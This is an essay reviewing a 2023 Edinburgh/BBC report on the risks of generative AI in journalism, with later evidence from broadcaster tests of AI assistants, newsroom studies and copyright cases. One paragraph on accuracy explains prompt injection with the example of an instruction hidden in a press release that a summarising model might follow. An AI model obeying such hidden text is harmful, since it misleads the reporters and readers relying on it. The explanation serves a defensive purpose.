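# "Generative AI and Journalism: A Rapid Risk-Based Review" by Bronwyn Jones, Rhianne Jones and Ewa Luger

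## What the review is and how it was made

*Generative AI & Journalism: A Rapid Risk-Based Review*, by Bronwyn Jones, Rhianne Jones and Ewa Luger, is an 11-page guide to the harm that generative AI could do if news organisations use it in their work. It is dated 6 June 2023 and came out of a collaboration between the University of Edinburgh and BBC Research and Development, the broadcaster's technology research department. It covers 19 risks under editorial, legal and societal headings, and five conditions that make those risks worse.

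Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or computer code from patterns learned in large bodies of data. A large language model is the kind that produces text. Its developers train it on a large amount of writing, much of it from the web, until it is good at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It then answers a question by adding one likely word or fragment at a time. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, let people use such a model through a chat window, so a reporter with no technical training could ask it for a summary, a headline or a whole article.

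The review appeared about six months after that release, when many newsrooms were trying the tools but few had rules for them. WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, surveyed 101 journalists, editors and other news staff in late April and early May 2023, and 49% said their newsrooms were using tools like ChatGPT. When asked about rules, only 20% said they had guidelines from management, while 49% said journalists could use the tools as they saw fit, 3% said their publications did not allow them, and 29% said they were not using generative AI. That 29% is well below the 51% who said their newsroom was not actively working with generative AI, so some journalists were probably using it in newsrooms that had no project of their own.

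Use within each newsroom was still limited. *Survey* (Maher, 2023), an article in the trade publication Press Gazette that the review links to, reports that 39% of the same respondents thought no more than one in twenty of their colleagues used generative AI every week. A survey of 101 people is only a rough guide, but another from the same months found a similar pattern. According to Google's *How AI is generating change in newsrooms worldwide* (2023), JournalismAI, a London School of Economics project supported by Google's news programme, surveyed 105 news organisations in 46 countries between April and July 2023. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that 85% of respondents had experimented with generative AI, but only a third believed their organisations were ready for the challenges of adopting AI.

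### The authors and their project

Two of the three authors worked for the BBC. Bronwyn Jones split her time between reporting for the broadcaster and studying AI, algorithms and automation in news production as a Translational Fellow at the University of Edinburgh. Rhianne Jones led work on responsible innovation at BBC Research and Development. Ewa Luger was Professor of Human Data Interaction at Edinburgh and co-director of its Institute for Design Informatics. She also co-directed Bridging Responsible AI Divides, a research programme on the arts, humanities and AI that included Bronwyn Jones's fellowship. Bronwyn Jones later held a policy fellowship at the UK culture department (Design Informatics, *Bronwyn Jones*) and co-wrote a longer follow-up report, *Generative AI & Journalism* (Galanos and Jones, 2024).

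The authors' jobs gave them access that outside researchers seldom get, but also a stake in the organisation they were studying. The review ends with short biographies of all three but does not discuss how their employment might shape the findings. Bronwyn and Rhianne Jones later defended research by people with "skin in the game" in a conference abstract, *Making news work* (Jones and Jones, 2024), provided that the researchers make their underlying values explicit. One effect of their employment is that the review's entry on editorial values takes its example from public service media, the broadcasters that, like the BBC, have a public remit and duties of impartiality and universal service. A small commercial publisher has other commitments and much less money for checking software.

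The review was an output of a project called Building Public Value via Intelligible AI. The project belonged to PETRAS, a UK research centre for the cybersecurity of internet-connected devices, which the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funding body, paid for. The connection with journalism is less odd than it sounds, since the plan took in voice assistants that read out headlines as well as automated writing and personalised news. The project record at the University of Edinburgh gives three kinds of work:

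- six workshops at which technologists and journalists would discuss scenarios of the future
- help for BBC policy teams in writing guidelines
- teaching materials for BBC staff

The project ran from 1 October 2022 to 31 March 2023, so it was planned before ChatGPT was released. Its published description mentions synthetic media but doesn't name generative AI. The review links to a Washington Post article of 2 June 2023, four days before the review's date, so the authors kept working after the project formally ended.

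The review built on an earlier PETRAS project under the same grant. In *Intelligible Cloud & Edge AI (ICE-AI)*, Luger and Jones (2022) summarised research with the BBC between September 2019 and May 2022. They concluded that difficulty in understanding AI was a primary barrier to its adoption, and that institutions were poorly prepared for it. In the introduction to the 2023 review, Jones, Jones and Luger likewise write that the news industry lacks an advanced understanding of how generative AI works, when it fails and what safeguards it needs.

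Jones and colleagues wrote the review for newsroom leaders and journalists as a quick way into a fast-moving discussion, with links to further reading. The Journalist's Resource's *AI in the newsroom*, an article on research at the BBC and the Associated Press, calls it a primer, which is fair. Jones and colleagues warn that it is not a comprehensive analysis.

### The evidence behind it

The review describes its evidence in one sentence. The work included a review of existing research and "grey literature" (reports and other papers from outside academic publishing), expert workshops with BBC staff, and interviews and focus groups with BBC journalists. The authors do not say how many people took part, when the work was done, how they chose participants or how they analysed what they heard, and they quote no interviewee. Readers cannot tell which of the 19 risks came from BBC staff and which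 came from the authors' reading.

Jones, Jones and Luger give some of the missing detail in other publications, most fully in a chapter for D'Arma, Michalis and colleagues (2025), *Challenges and Developments in Public Service Journalism*. The chapter covers three projects with the BBC between 2020 and 2023, for which they held semi-structured interviews with fourteen journalists and ran nine workshops of one to two hours each. In three of the workshops, groups of six to ten BBC journalists imagined present and future uses of AI in news and discussed the ethical and professional consequences. These three are the closest match for the "focus groups", though the later description of methods does not use that term. The other six workshops included both academics and people from industry.

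The chapter describes a much smaller evidence base for the risks of generative AI in particular, consisting of desk research and one workshop with news managers, journalists, technologists and academics. The authors cite the 2023 review at this point.

Jones, Jones and Luger (2022), in *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'*, analysed fourteen interviews and found that AI was spreading through BBC news production while journalists relied on guesswork and imagination to explain it. This is useful evidence for the review's claim that poor understanding leads people to use AI badly, and the review links to the article twice. But the article was published on 26 November 2022, days before ChatGPT came out, so it cannot show how journalists reacted to ChatGPT. Some of the workshops may have had the same limit. The Centre for Data, Culture & Society's *Public Service Media & AI* lists the themes of what appears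 to be the industry and academic series, and one of them is "NLP & Voice", meaning the processing of written and spoken language. The 2025 chapter lists generative AI and natural language processing in its place.

Most of the evidence that a reader can inspect is therefore published material, including academic papers, regulators' pages and many news stories from the first half of 2023. This suits a review meant to collect things that could go wrong, since one well-documented incident is enough to show that a problem can occur. These sources do not show how often problems occur, and neither does the fieldwork, as far as the authors describe it. All of the staff they interviewed worked for a single large, publicly funded broadcaster.

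### Structure

The review sorts the risks by the kind of harm. Editorial risks threaten professional standards, legal risks involve breaches of law or regulation, and societal risks are undesirable consequences for groups or for society at large. The authors expect societal risks to build up over a longer time. Each category ends with "compounding factors", which are conditions that aggravate several of the risks at once.

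| Category | Risks | Compounding factors |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial | **7:** inaccuracy and fabrication; lack of source transparency; plagiarism; bias; undermining editorial values; lower quality; breaching audience expectations | **2:** inappropriate use; lack of transparency and explainability |
| Legal and regulatory | **5:** copyright infringement; libel and defamation; data privacy breaches; onerous terms of use and contracts; data leaks | **1:** fast technical change and slow legal responses |
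| Societal | **7:** disruption of the business model; pollution of the information ecosystem; loss of trust in information and media; disruption to jobs; centralised power; reproducing inequalities; environmental damage | **2:** rush to automate; AI embedded in other products |

The review's 19 risk headings overlap. Bias, for example, appears as an editorial risk in a single newsroom's output and also as a societal risk, the combined effect of many newsrooms' output.

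Each editorial or legal entry has four parts in a fixed order: a statement of the risk, a paragraph headed "why", the implications for news organisations, and examples. Societal entries have only the first two parts, with any examples included in the explanation. Each compounding factor has its own short passage.

The entry on data leaks, one of the shortest, shows the format well. The risk is that staff type sensitive or confidential material into a generative AI tool. Once the material is on the provider's servers, staff cannot get it back, and it could leak to other people. Under "why", the authors state that companies use such material to train their models further and that nobody outside knows what else they do with it. The implication is that the tool could share or reconstruct the material in a later answer. In the first of two examples, workers in Samsung's semiconductor business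 entered source code for a new program, internal meeting notes and hardware data. In the second, a bug in ChatGPT temporarily exposed users' chat histories to other users.

The Samsung and ChatGPT cases don't come from journalism, so an editor has to supply the newsroom equivalent, such as notes from an interview with a confidential source. The Samsung case shows how easily staff can enter confidential material into an AI tool, and the ChatGPT bug shows that stored conversations can leak. Neither case shows a model learning a secret from one user and repeating it to another, which is the risk described under "implications". The entry doesn't estimate how likely this is or distinguish free public accounts from business contracts with stricter terms. It also doesn't name a safeguard, though a newsroom could easily draw one from it, such as telling staff what they must not paste into an outside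 tool.

### What "risk-based" means here

In ordinary risk management, an organisation scores each risk for likelihood and severity, often from one to five, and multiplies the two scores. A likely but minor problem might score 5 × 1 = 5, and a less likely but serious one 2 × 5 = 10, so the second would get attention first. Lawmakers use "risk-based" in a related sense, for rules that are stricter for more dangerous uses.

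By "risk-based", Jones and colleagues mean only that they arranged the subject by its risks. They assign no likelihood, severity or priority to any entry. They list fabrication first but do not call it the most serious risk, and they give the carbon footprint of AI models the same formal standing as libel. They come nearest to setting a threshold in the societal section, where they say they considered how frequent and significant the consequences were, and how many people they affected, before counting something as a societal risk. They give no figures for these tests and do not name any candidate that failed them.

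In another chapter of the volume by D'Arma and colleagues, Anis Rahman sorts newsroom uses of AI into two levels of risk. Rahman rates producing stories from a template and a consistent data feed as low risk, along with moderating readers' comments. Rahman rates writing new stories from prompts and several data sources as high risk, and advises that a person review the output before publication. Two levels are crude, but an editor can act on them immediately. The 2023 review describes what might go wrong in much more detail, but leaves readers to rank the risks themselves.

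Such a list is most useful as a set of questions to ask before a newsroom adopts a tool. Suppose an editor wants software to summarise recorded interviews. The entry on fabrication would prompt the editor to check whether the summaries contain things nobody said. The legal entries would prompt the editor to ask where the recordings go and what rights the provider acquires over them, which someone in a hurry could easily miss. The headings also help divide the work between lawyers, who should handle contracts, and editors, who should handle audience expectations.

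The authors do not compare the risks of AI with the errors that people already make, so an editor cannot learn from the review whether the software is riskier than a human reporter. They also deliberately leave out benefits and point readers to other resources for them. That was a reasonable choice in June 2023, when 70% of respondents to the WAN-IFRA survey already expected the tools to be helpful. But a newsroom deciding whether to adopt a tool needs an estimate of what it would save or improve, and has to find that elsewhere. It also has to check the explanations under "why" against the product it means to buy, since they describe the systems of spring 2023 and the authors note that the document reflects the time of writing.

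## Risks to accuracy, editorial values and public trust

Jones and colleagues argue that language models put accuracy at risk because they reproduce patterns in their training text and are not designed to establish whether a statement is true. The models can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so their errors look plausible. A reporter who doubts a colleague's sentence can ask where it came from, but in spring 2023 most AI tools could not show their sources. When asked for references, ChatGPT would make them up, sometimes attaching a real person's name to a work that did not exist. Meta had already withdrawn the public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific material, after three days because it invented facts and citations.

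Editors then have to catch these errors. Sub-editors rely on reporters to find and weigh sources, and have learned to notice human mistakes. Jones and colleagues warn that they could find a machine's mistakes harder to spot, whether the reporter used the tool openly or in secret. The newsroom remains responsible for whatever it publishes, including anything defamatory, and OpenAI's terms made users responsible for the accuracy of ChatGPT's output. Journalists would therefore have to check everything beyond accepted knowledge, often without a source to check it against. The provider can also change its model at any time, so an editor investigating a complaint may be unable to reproduce the faulty answer.

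The claim about editors is the least certain part of this argument, since the authors cite no test of how well editors catch machine errors. The difficulty of catching them must also depend on the task. A reporter can check a summary of an interview against the recording, but has no recording to check when a chatbot supplies a background fact from its training.

### Four cases of false material

The German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tried using GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, to write fact boxes, which give background information alongside an article. Staff found "fictional numbers, wrongly connected facts, and hallucinations", and the boxes took longer to sub-edit than those written by people. Because this was a trial, it is mainly evidence that checking can take more time than the software saves.

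CNET, a technology publisher, ran AI-written articles and had to issue multiple corrections. It said its editors had edited and fact-checked its AI-generated personal finance explainers. CNET is therefore the closest match for the failure Jones and colleagues describe, in which plausible errors get past a human check.

A researcher outside the Guardian's newsroom asked ChatGPT a question, and it cited a Guardian article that did not exist. The journalist named as its author found the reference plausible enough to look for it in the newspaper's archive. The case shows that a fabrication can be convincing even to the person best placed to recognise it, and that a newspaper can lose time to AI errors even if its own staff do not use the technology.

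A hoaxer used ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E to produce an opinion piece about women's use of fake tan, which The Irish Times published. The newspaper apologised and reviewed how it checks material before publication. Newspapers dealt with hoax contributors long before 2023, but generative AI made it easier to produce a convincing article and a picture to go with it.

CNET appears again in the entries on plagiarism, lower quality and audience expectations, so one publisher's experiment supports four of the seven editorial risks. A reader who counted examples would overestimate the amount of separate evidence.

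The entry on accuracy also confuses prompt injection with data poisoning. Jones and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way for bad actors to "subvert training data", but it is data poisoning that plants material in the data before or during training. Prompt injection works through the input to a trained model. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a press release, and a model that a reporter had asked to summarise the release might follow that instruction instead. A newsroom can do little about another company's training data, but it can control which outside documents it gives a tool and what the tool has permission to do.

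### Editorial values

A news organisation can write down its professional standards, such as a requirement to check quotations. Jones and colleagues argue that values such as impartiality and fairness are harder to put into rules, because people interpret them differently and their meaning changes over time. Journalists learn to apply these values through experience and discussion with colleagues. A newsroom therefore cannot capture impartiality in a simple instruction to a model.

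A newsroom cannot easily find out whether a model suits its values. Most developers do not reveal enough about their systems for an outsider to judge, and news organisations have no control over how companies build them. Partiality could then enter news coverage through many small uses of a model, none of which breaks a rule. Political bias in the training data might affect the wording of a story, or the model might treat some groups differently from others. Jones and colleagues add that relying on another company's system to choose words could call a newsroom's independence into question.

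The review gives no separate example of a gradual, unnoticed change in values. It refers back to its earlier cases of biased, plagiarised and inaccurate material, but these are breaches of standards and do not show such a change, so in June 2023 this part of the review was a prediction.

A study of four Norwegian newsrooms allows a partial test. In *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) followed the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet through the September 2025 parliamentary election. Between January and November they held 13 interviews with nine people: the manager responsible for AI in each newsroom, interviewed before and after the election, and five journalists who worked on the party selection quizzes, which show voters which party is closest to their own views.

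TV2 gave its quiz, which users completed 918,000 times, to a student intern with AI tools to help. One AI-generated question contained the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use as an argument, but the intern did not recognise it as political. She sent the quiz round for comment, an ordinary newsroom check, and removed the phrase after an economics journalist noticed it. This is very close to what Jones and colleagues predicted, since the slant was in the wording and the person using the tool missed it.

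NRK had a related problem when it tried to use AI to fact-check live debates. Its AI manager estimated that a debate might contain 300 claims, of which perhaps three were worth checking, and the system could not identify them. Choosing them takes the kind of judgement that, according to Jones and colleagues, journalists develop through practice.

Reisjå and Løvlie are more worried about what happens to that judgement over time. The economics journalist needed the time to read the quiz and the knowledge to spot the phrase. Newsrooms adopt AI partly to save time, and TV2 gave the work to someone with little experience of political journalism. Newsrooms that continue this way may lose the expertise they need to supervise the tools. The intern said four or five errors in the quiz were her fault because she had not checked properly. NRK's quiz maker, the most experienced in the study, gave up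 on the software because correcting its output took longer than doing the work himself, much as Bayerischer Rundfunk had found with GPT-3.

But the evidence is thin. The study contains one clear case of slanted wording, and the researchers did not compare the quizzes with ones made without AI. Reisjå was on study leave from NRK, which helped with access but, the researchers acknowledge, brought a risk of bias. The researchers say they cannot determine whether AI had an undue influence on election coverage. The journalists from NRK, VG and TV2 were sure it had made no difference to their content, while the one from Dagbladet said he didn't know.

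Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *FAccT-Checked* after reading about 200 publications. They argue that journalists gradually defer to language models through habit and workflow design, without any explicit decision to do so. They interpret other people's research, so their argument makes the prediction more plausible but does not show how often this happens.

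### Bias, plagiarism and over-reliance

Generative models can reproduce the prejudice and abuse in their training data. In one example from the review, a female journalist of Asian heritage found that Lensa, a portrait-generating app, sexualised her but showed her male colleagues as astronauts and explorers. Lensa is a consumer app, so the case is only indirect evidence about news. Jones and colleagues argue that if many newsrooms used biased tools, the combined effect could reinforce inequality across society. Models also work better in some languages than in others, so some audiences could get a worse service.

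A model may plagiarise by repeating parts of its training text without credit, which can also lead to copyright claims. CNET's articles closely resembled other publishers' work in structure and phrasing. The reliability of software for detecting plagiarism or AI-written text is disputed, so an editor cannot depend on it to find the copying. A related risk to quality is that newsrooms using the same few tools may all end up publishing the same bland prose.

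Two of the compounding factors make all these problems harder to catch. One is inappropriate use, which includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Jones and colleagues think words such as "knows" and "thinks" encourage people to overestimate the software. They also warn against blanket mistrust, which could stop newsrooms from using AI where it would help. The other factor is that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so a newsroom may be unable to properly answer a complaint about it.

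Some later evidence points to careless use. *Breaking the News?* (Mattis and de Vreese, 2025), a review of 127 publications on generative AI in journalism, cites a study by Brigham and colleagues which found that journalists had entered sensitive material into ChatGPT and published generated articles with very minor edits. In Norway, the Dagbladet journalist did not know whether the colleagues who checked his quiz had used AI. A newsroom could therefore use a model to check its own work without realising.

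### From the newsroom to public trust

People formed their expectations of journalism when humans wrote the news. Jones and colleagues conclude that a newsroom could lose trust whether or not it discloses its use of AI. CNET responded to this problem by changing the byline on its AI-assisted articles to "CNET Money" and adding a disclaimer. Jones and colleagues say best practice was unclear, and warn that widely differing approaches could make audiences uneasy about journalism in general.

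Later research has not resolved the dilemma. According to Mattis and de Vreese, readers generally want news organisations to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure may backfire because many readers are critical of that use. The Norwegian newsrooms all had policies requiring labels in January 2025, but Reisjå and Løvlie found that labelling became less clear and consistent during the year. Dagbladet dropped its labels because AI had become involved in so many parts of the writing process. None of the four party quizzes carried a label. A European Union transparency rule for AI-generated text began to apply only in August 2026, as the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) explains.

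The review's section on societal risks also covers a threat from outside the newsroom. Generative AI makes false material cheap to produce, both for propagandists and for "content farms", websites that imitate news outlets to earn advertising money. Developers may then train new models on this material, which could worsen the models' output. Once people know that convincing fakes are common, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". Jones and colleagues fear that people who can no longer tell what is true will stop following the news, leaving public debate less informed and weakening engagement with democracy.

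*Generative AI and Journalism* offers little evidence for the later steps in this long chain of causes. Trust in news has fallen. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, in which overall trust stood at 37%, its lowest level since 2015, and 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news. These figures do not show that AI caused the fall, because trust in news depends on much else, including politics.

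The evidence on whether chatbots spread propaganda is mixed. In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Their questions were based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. A month later, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported that Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, had found chatbots passing on material from sanctioned Russian state outlets.

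### The BBC and European tests

The largest tests of AI and news measure the answers that assistants give to the public, not the tools that journalists use in newsrooms, where a reporter can choose the documents and an editor can check the result.

The BBC ran its first test in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. It put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity, and asked them to use BBC articles where possible. The BBC normally blocks these assistants from its websites but lifted the blocks for the test. BBC journalists with expertise in each topic rated the answers on seven criteria, including accuracy, sourcing and impartiality.

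The BBC found significant issues in 51% of the answers. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors. The BBC also reports that 13% of quotations from its articles were wrong or missing from the cited article, but it calculated this by dividing eight faulty quotations by the 62 answers that contained BBC quotations. If some of those answers contained more than one quotation, the true share of faulty quotations was lower.

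Some faults concerned impartiality more than fact. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited the BBC when they described the proposed limits on access to assisted dying in the UK as "strict", the word used by the MP who had put forward the bill. As with TV2's quiz question, one side's language appeared in an apparently neutral text.

A larger test followed with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public service broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 organisations in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of the same four assistants, in 14 languages. According to DW (2025), they collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, and journalists evaluated 2,709 of them without knowing which assistant had written each one. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common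 problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the overall figure considerably, as the rate for the other three assistants together was about 34%. Assistants did worst on fast-moving or disputed stories, which make up much of the news. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had significant issues, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

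In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. This is only a rough measure of progress, because the organisers had changed parts of the method. The broadcasters also had an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. They did not assess human-written summaries in the same way, so nobody knows how many of those the journalists would have faulted.

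The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared in 2026. Advanced Television was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026. Those figures are a poor guide to current error rates because they describe products from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced.

### Which claims have dated

The review's most dated claim is that language models cannot reliably provide sources. Many assistants now search the web and link to what they find. Perplexity cited at least one BBC source in every answer in the BBC's first test, and the TV2 intern preferred Google's NotebookLM because it gave clear references to the party programmes. In *Revealed*, the British think tank IPPR analysed more than 2,500 links from four AI tools and found that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC.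 The BBC normally blocks the assistants, which may explain part of that result.

A link gives an editor something to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. According to heise's *European Broadcasting Union*, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT invented credible-looking links that didn't work, and Perplexity attributed a description of the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán to a German news programme, but the page it cited did not contain the description. A real source can also be outdated or unsuitable. When the BBC asked for the latest on Scottish independence, Copilot relied on a live page from 2022 and described a campaign by a first minister who had since left office. In the European test, Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk with material from a satirical segment on Radio France.

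Jones and colleagues also wrote that language models only manipulate the form of language and do not reason. That claim is much harder to defend now that developers train models to work through problems in steps. But even a model that reasons well can reach a false conclusion from an outdated page, so the advice to check the source still applies.

These mistakes may harm news organisations that had no part in them, including those that never use AI. BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, based on a survey of 2,000 UK adults in May 2025, found that people who see errors in AI summaries blame news providers as well as AI developers. The EBU report cites BBC research in which 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. Jones and colleagues warned in 2023 that false output could damage the reputations of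 news organisations, but their main concern was newsrooms' own use of AI.

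## Risks to copyright, legal liability, jobs and the news business

A news organisation that uses generative AI may publish something the model copied from another person's work, and AI companies may also copy the organisation's own journalism. The review's copyright entry is mainly about the first risk. Jones and colleagues reason that developers train models on material scraped from the web without its creators' permission, so a newsroom that uses the output could face a claim from one of those creators. It was also unclear whether anyone could own the copyright in AI output, so a newsroom might be unable to stop a rival reusing an AI-made illustration. Openly using the tools could also damage a newsroom's relationships with artists and photographers who feel the tools exploit them.

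Jones and colleagues give much less space to publishers' own complaints. They mention under plagiarism that a model could repeat news reports without credit, and under business models that some news organisations were already asking for compensation. This emphasis suits a guide for people about to use the tools, but much of the later conflict has been over the publishers' own work. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023. The newspaper found that its content made up 1.2% of a recreated version of the data used to train an early OpenAI model, according to *Journalism Zero* (2025), a report from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism.

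AI companies argue that exceptions in copyright law cover training, and that machines should be free to "read" and "learn" from published material as people do. Publishers say the exceptions don't apply and that the companies should ask permission or pay.

### What the courts have decided

The review's main example of a lawsuit is the claim by Getty Images, a picture agency, against Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty's case in England went to trial in June 2025. Getty's central claim was that Stability had copied its pictures to train the model, but Getty dropped this claim during the trial. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty admitted it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

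That left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies, for example by importing them. Getty argued that making the model would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in the UK, so bringing the finished model into the country was also unlawful (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November 2025 in *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Stability had distributed model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The judge, Joanna Smith, held that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). It made no difference that the developers had stored copies of the pictures during training.

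Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Getty argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if it does not contain a copy, and Smith accepted that the point could have far-reaching effects on AI models and other software. She refused Stability permission to challenge her separate finding that it had infringed Getty's trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, but its ruling will leave other UK questions about AI and copyright open, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

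The biggest gap is that the court never decided whether training a model on copyright works without a licence is an infringement. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points this out, and adds that developers can avoid UK copyright law by training abroad. The judgment is also little help to an editor worried about the risk that Jones and colleagues put first, because Getty was suing the developer, not a customer who had published an image made with the model.

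In September 2026 a US federal appeals court upheld a ruling in favour of Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that an AI company had copied protected material to build its training data, and that the court rejected its defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Publishers can take some encouragement from this, but the defendant was a defunct legal research start-up. The court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

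Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court thought Google could be liable if answers from its Gemini assistant infringed copyright. Such an opinion does not bind the court, but it bears more directly on publishers' everyday worry that an assistant will reproduce their articles than the Getty or Thomson Reuters case does.

Jones and colleagues listed slow legal responses as a compounding factor, since technology changes faster than courts and legislators can act. They also expected the law to differ between countries. Both predictions have held up well. A newsroom that publishes internationally still has no single legal answer on whether training AI on copyrighted work is infringement, and the leading cases in England, the United States and the EU concern different acts by different kinds of company.

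### British policy and licensing deals

British governments have not settled the question by legislation either. *The future of news*, a 2024 report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, describes their attempts. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office proposed allowing companies to copy and analyse any published work for commercial purposes. The government dropped the plan after objections and set up a working group to write a code of practice, but that effort failed. By the time of the report, a new government was reportedly considering an opt-out, under which developers could use a work unless its owner objected.

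The committee warned against copying the EU's version of an opt-out, largely for practical reasons. Publishers can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away, but some crawlers ignore it. Publishers cannot tell whether a researcher or a company is running a crawler, and they fear losing their place in search results if they block crawlers in other ways. They also struggle to prove that a developer has used their work when they cannot see the training data. The committee therefore wanted, at a minimum, a way for owners to check whether their work had been used. The review had mentioned a similar idea in the EU's draft AI Act, which would have made companies disclose the copyrighted material they used.

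With the law unsettled, some publishers have sold AI companies access to their work. An owner can sue one developer and license another, as Getty did when it announced an agreement in June 2026 for OpenAI to display its pictures, a deal described by Gould (2026), in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*

In November 2024 BRAID, the Edinburgh research programme that Luger co-directed, held a workshop on such deals with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI's effects on society. Major news publishers, lawyers and AI specialists discussed the concerns that using news as data raised for publishers and the public, and possible safeguards. BRAID and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Journalism and generative AI* (2025) covers AI companies' use of news for training and for "grounding", in which an assistant finds articles relevant to a question and bases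 its answer on them.

A publisher's negotiating position depends partly on how the developer plans to use its content. A developer that mainly wants an archive for training can take most of the value at the start and may not need to renew the contract, while one that wants today's news for grounding needs continued access. The Lords committee set out both possibilities but could not say which would prevail. It also reported a sceptical view that the deals serve as insurance against lawsuits, which might lead publishers to sue smaller AI firms that cannot afford to pay.

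Publishers disagree about whether to sign deals with AI companies. The Tow Center interviewed 34 people for its report, 24 of them from news organisations, between May and October 2024. Their views of the deals ranged from "a really scary moment for journalism" to "it could be free money", though many welcomed the precedent that AI companies should pay. By May 2025, several dozen publishers had signed licensing agreements with OpenAI or revenue-sharing agreements with Perplexity, but most news organisations had neither a deal nor a lawsuit. Small publishers have less material to sell and can seldom afford to go to court. The Lords committee suggested making the market fairer through collective licensing, in which one body negotiates for many publishers.

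### Contracts, defamation and privacy

A reporter can take on legal obligations by accepting a tool's terms of use. Jones and colleagues explain that providers' terms often make the user the owner of both the text typed in and the answer that comes back, and therefore responsible for them. If the answer defames someone, the newsroom may face the claim, and it may also have agreed to indemnify the provider, that is, to cover its losses. The provider may still keep the right to reuse everything, including as training data.

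A reporter who pastes a document received under a non-disclosure agreement into a generative AI tool may break that agreement by giving the provider access and rights to the document, even if nobody else ever sees it. This risk is separate from the risk of a data leak. Jones and colleagues give no example of a newsroom that lost money this way and do not compare the terms of particular products. Their entry gives newsrooms a reason to read a provider's contract, but it does not show how often the terms cause trouble.

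The entry on defamation cites ChatGPT's false claim that an Australian mayor had served time in prison for bribery. The mayor planned to sue OpenAI. In a second example, ChatGPT invented an accusation of sexual assault against a law professor and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. A reporter might copy damaging falsehoods like these, but neither case tested a news organisation's liability. Jones and colleagues also mention contempt of court through "triangulation of data". An AI tool might, for instance, combine harmless details from several sources and so identify someone whose name a court has ordered the media to withhold.

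The main privacy uncertainty in 2023 was whether developers had used personal data lawfully. Training data might include private messages, or text written by children too young to consent. Italy's regulator suspected that ChatGPT breached the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and temporarily ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal information. OpenAI responded by giving European users ways to opt out and to request deletion. Those changes gave individuals more control but did not settle whether a newsroom could use the tools and still meet its own data protection duties, a wider question that Jones and colleagues raised.

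### Jobs and skills

Jones and colleagues warn that generative AI could reduce the number of entry-level jobs in journalism. These jobs often consist of reading and summarising documents or writing short briefs, which a language model can speed up. Fewer such jobs would leave young journalists, especially those without elite backgrounds, with fewer ways into the profession. The journalists who remained might lose skills they no longer practised, or spend their days checking AI output in what Jones and colleagues call "factory line" work. Jones and colleagues also warn that a news organisation could breach its own commitments on workers' rights by buying AI products, because AI companies rely on people to label and filter data, sometimes in poor conditions.

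"Generative AI and Journalism" says that whether any of this happens depends on how news organisations manage the change, including what managers value when they allocate money and set editorial priorities. For example, a manager could use the time AI saves on summaries to send a trainee out reporting, or could cut the trainee's job.

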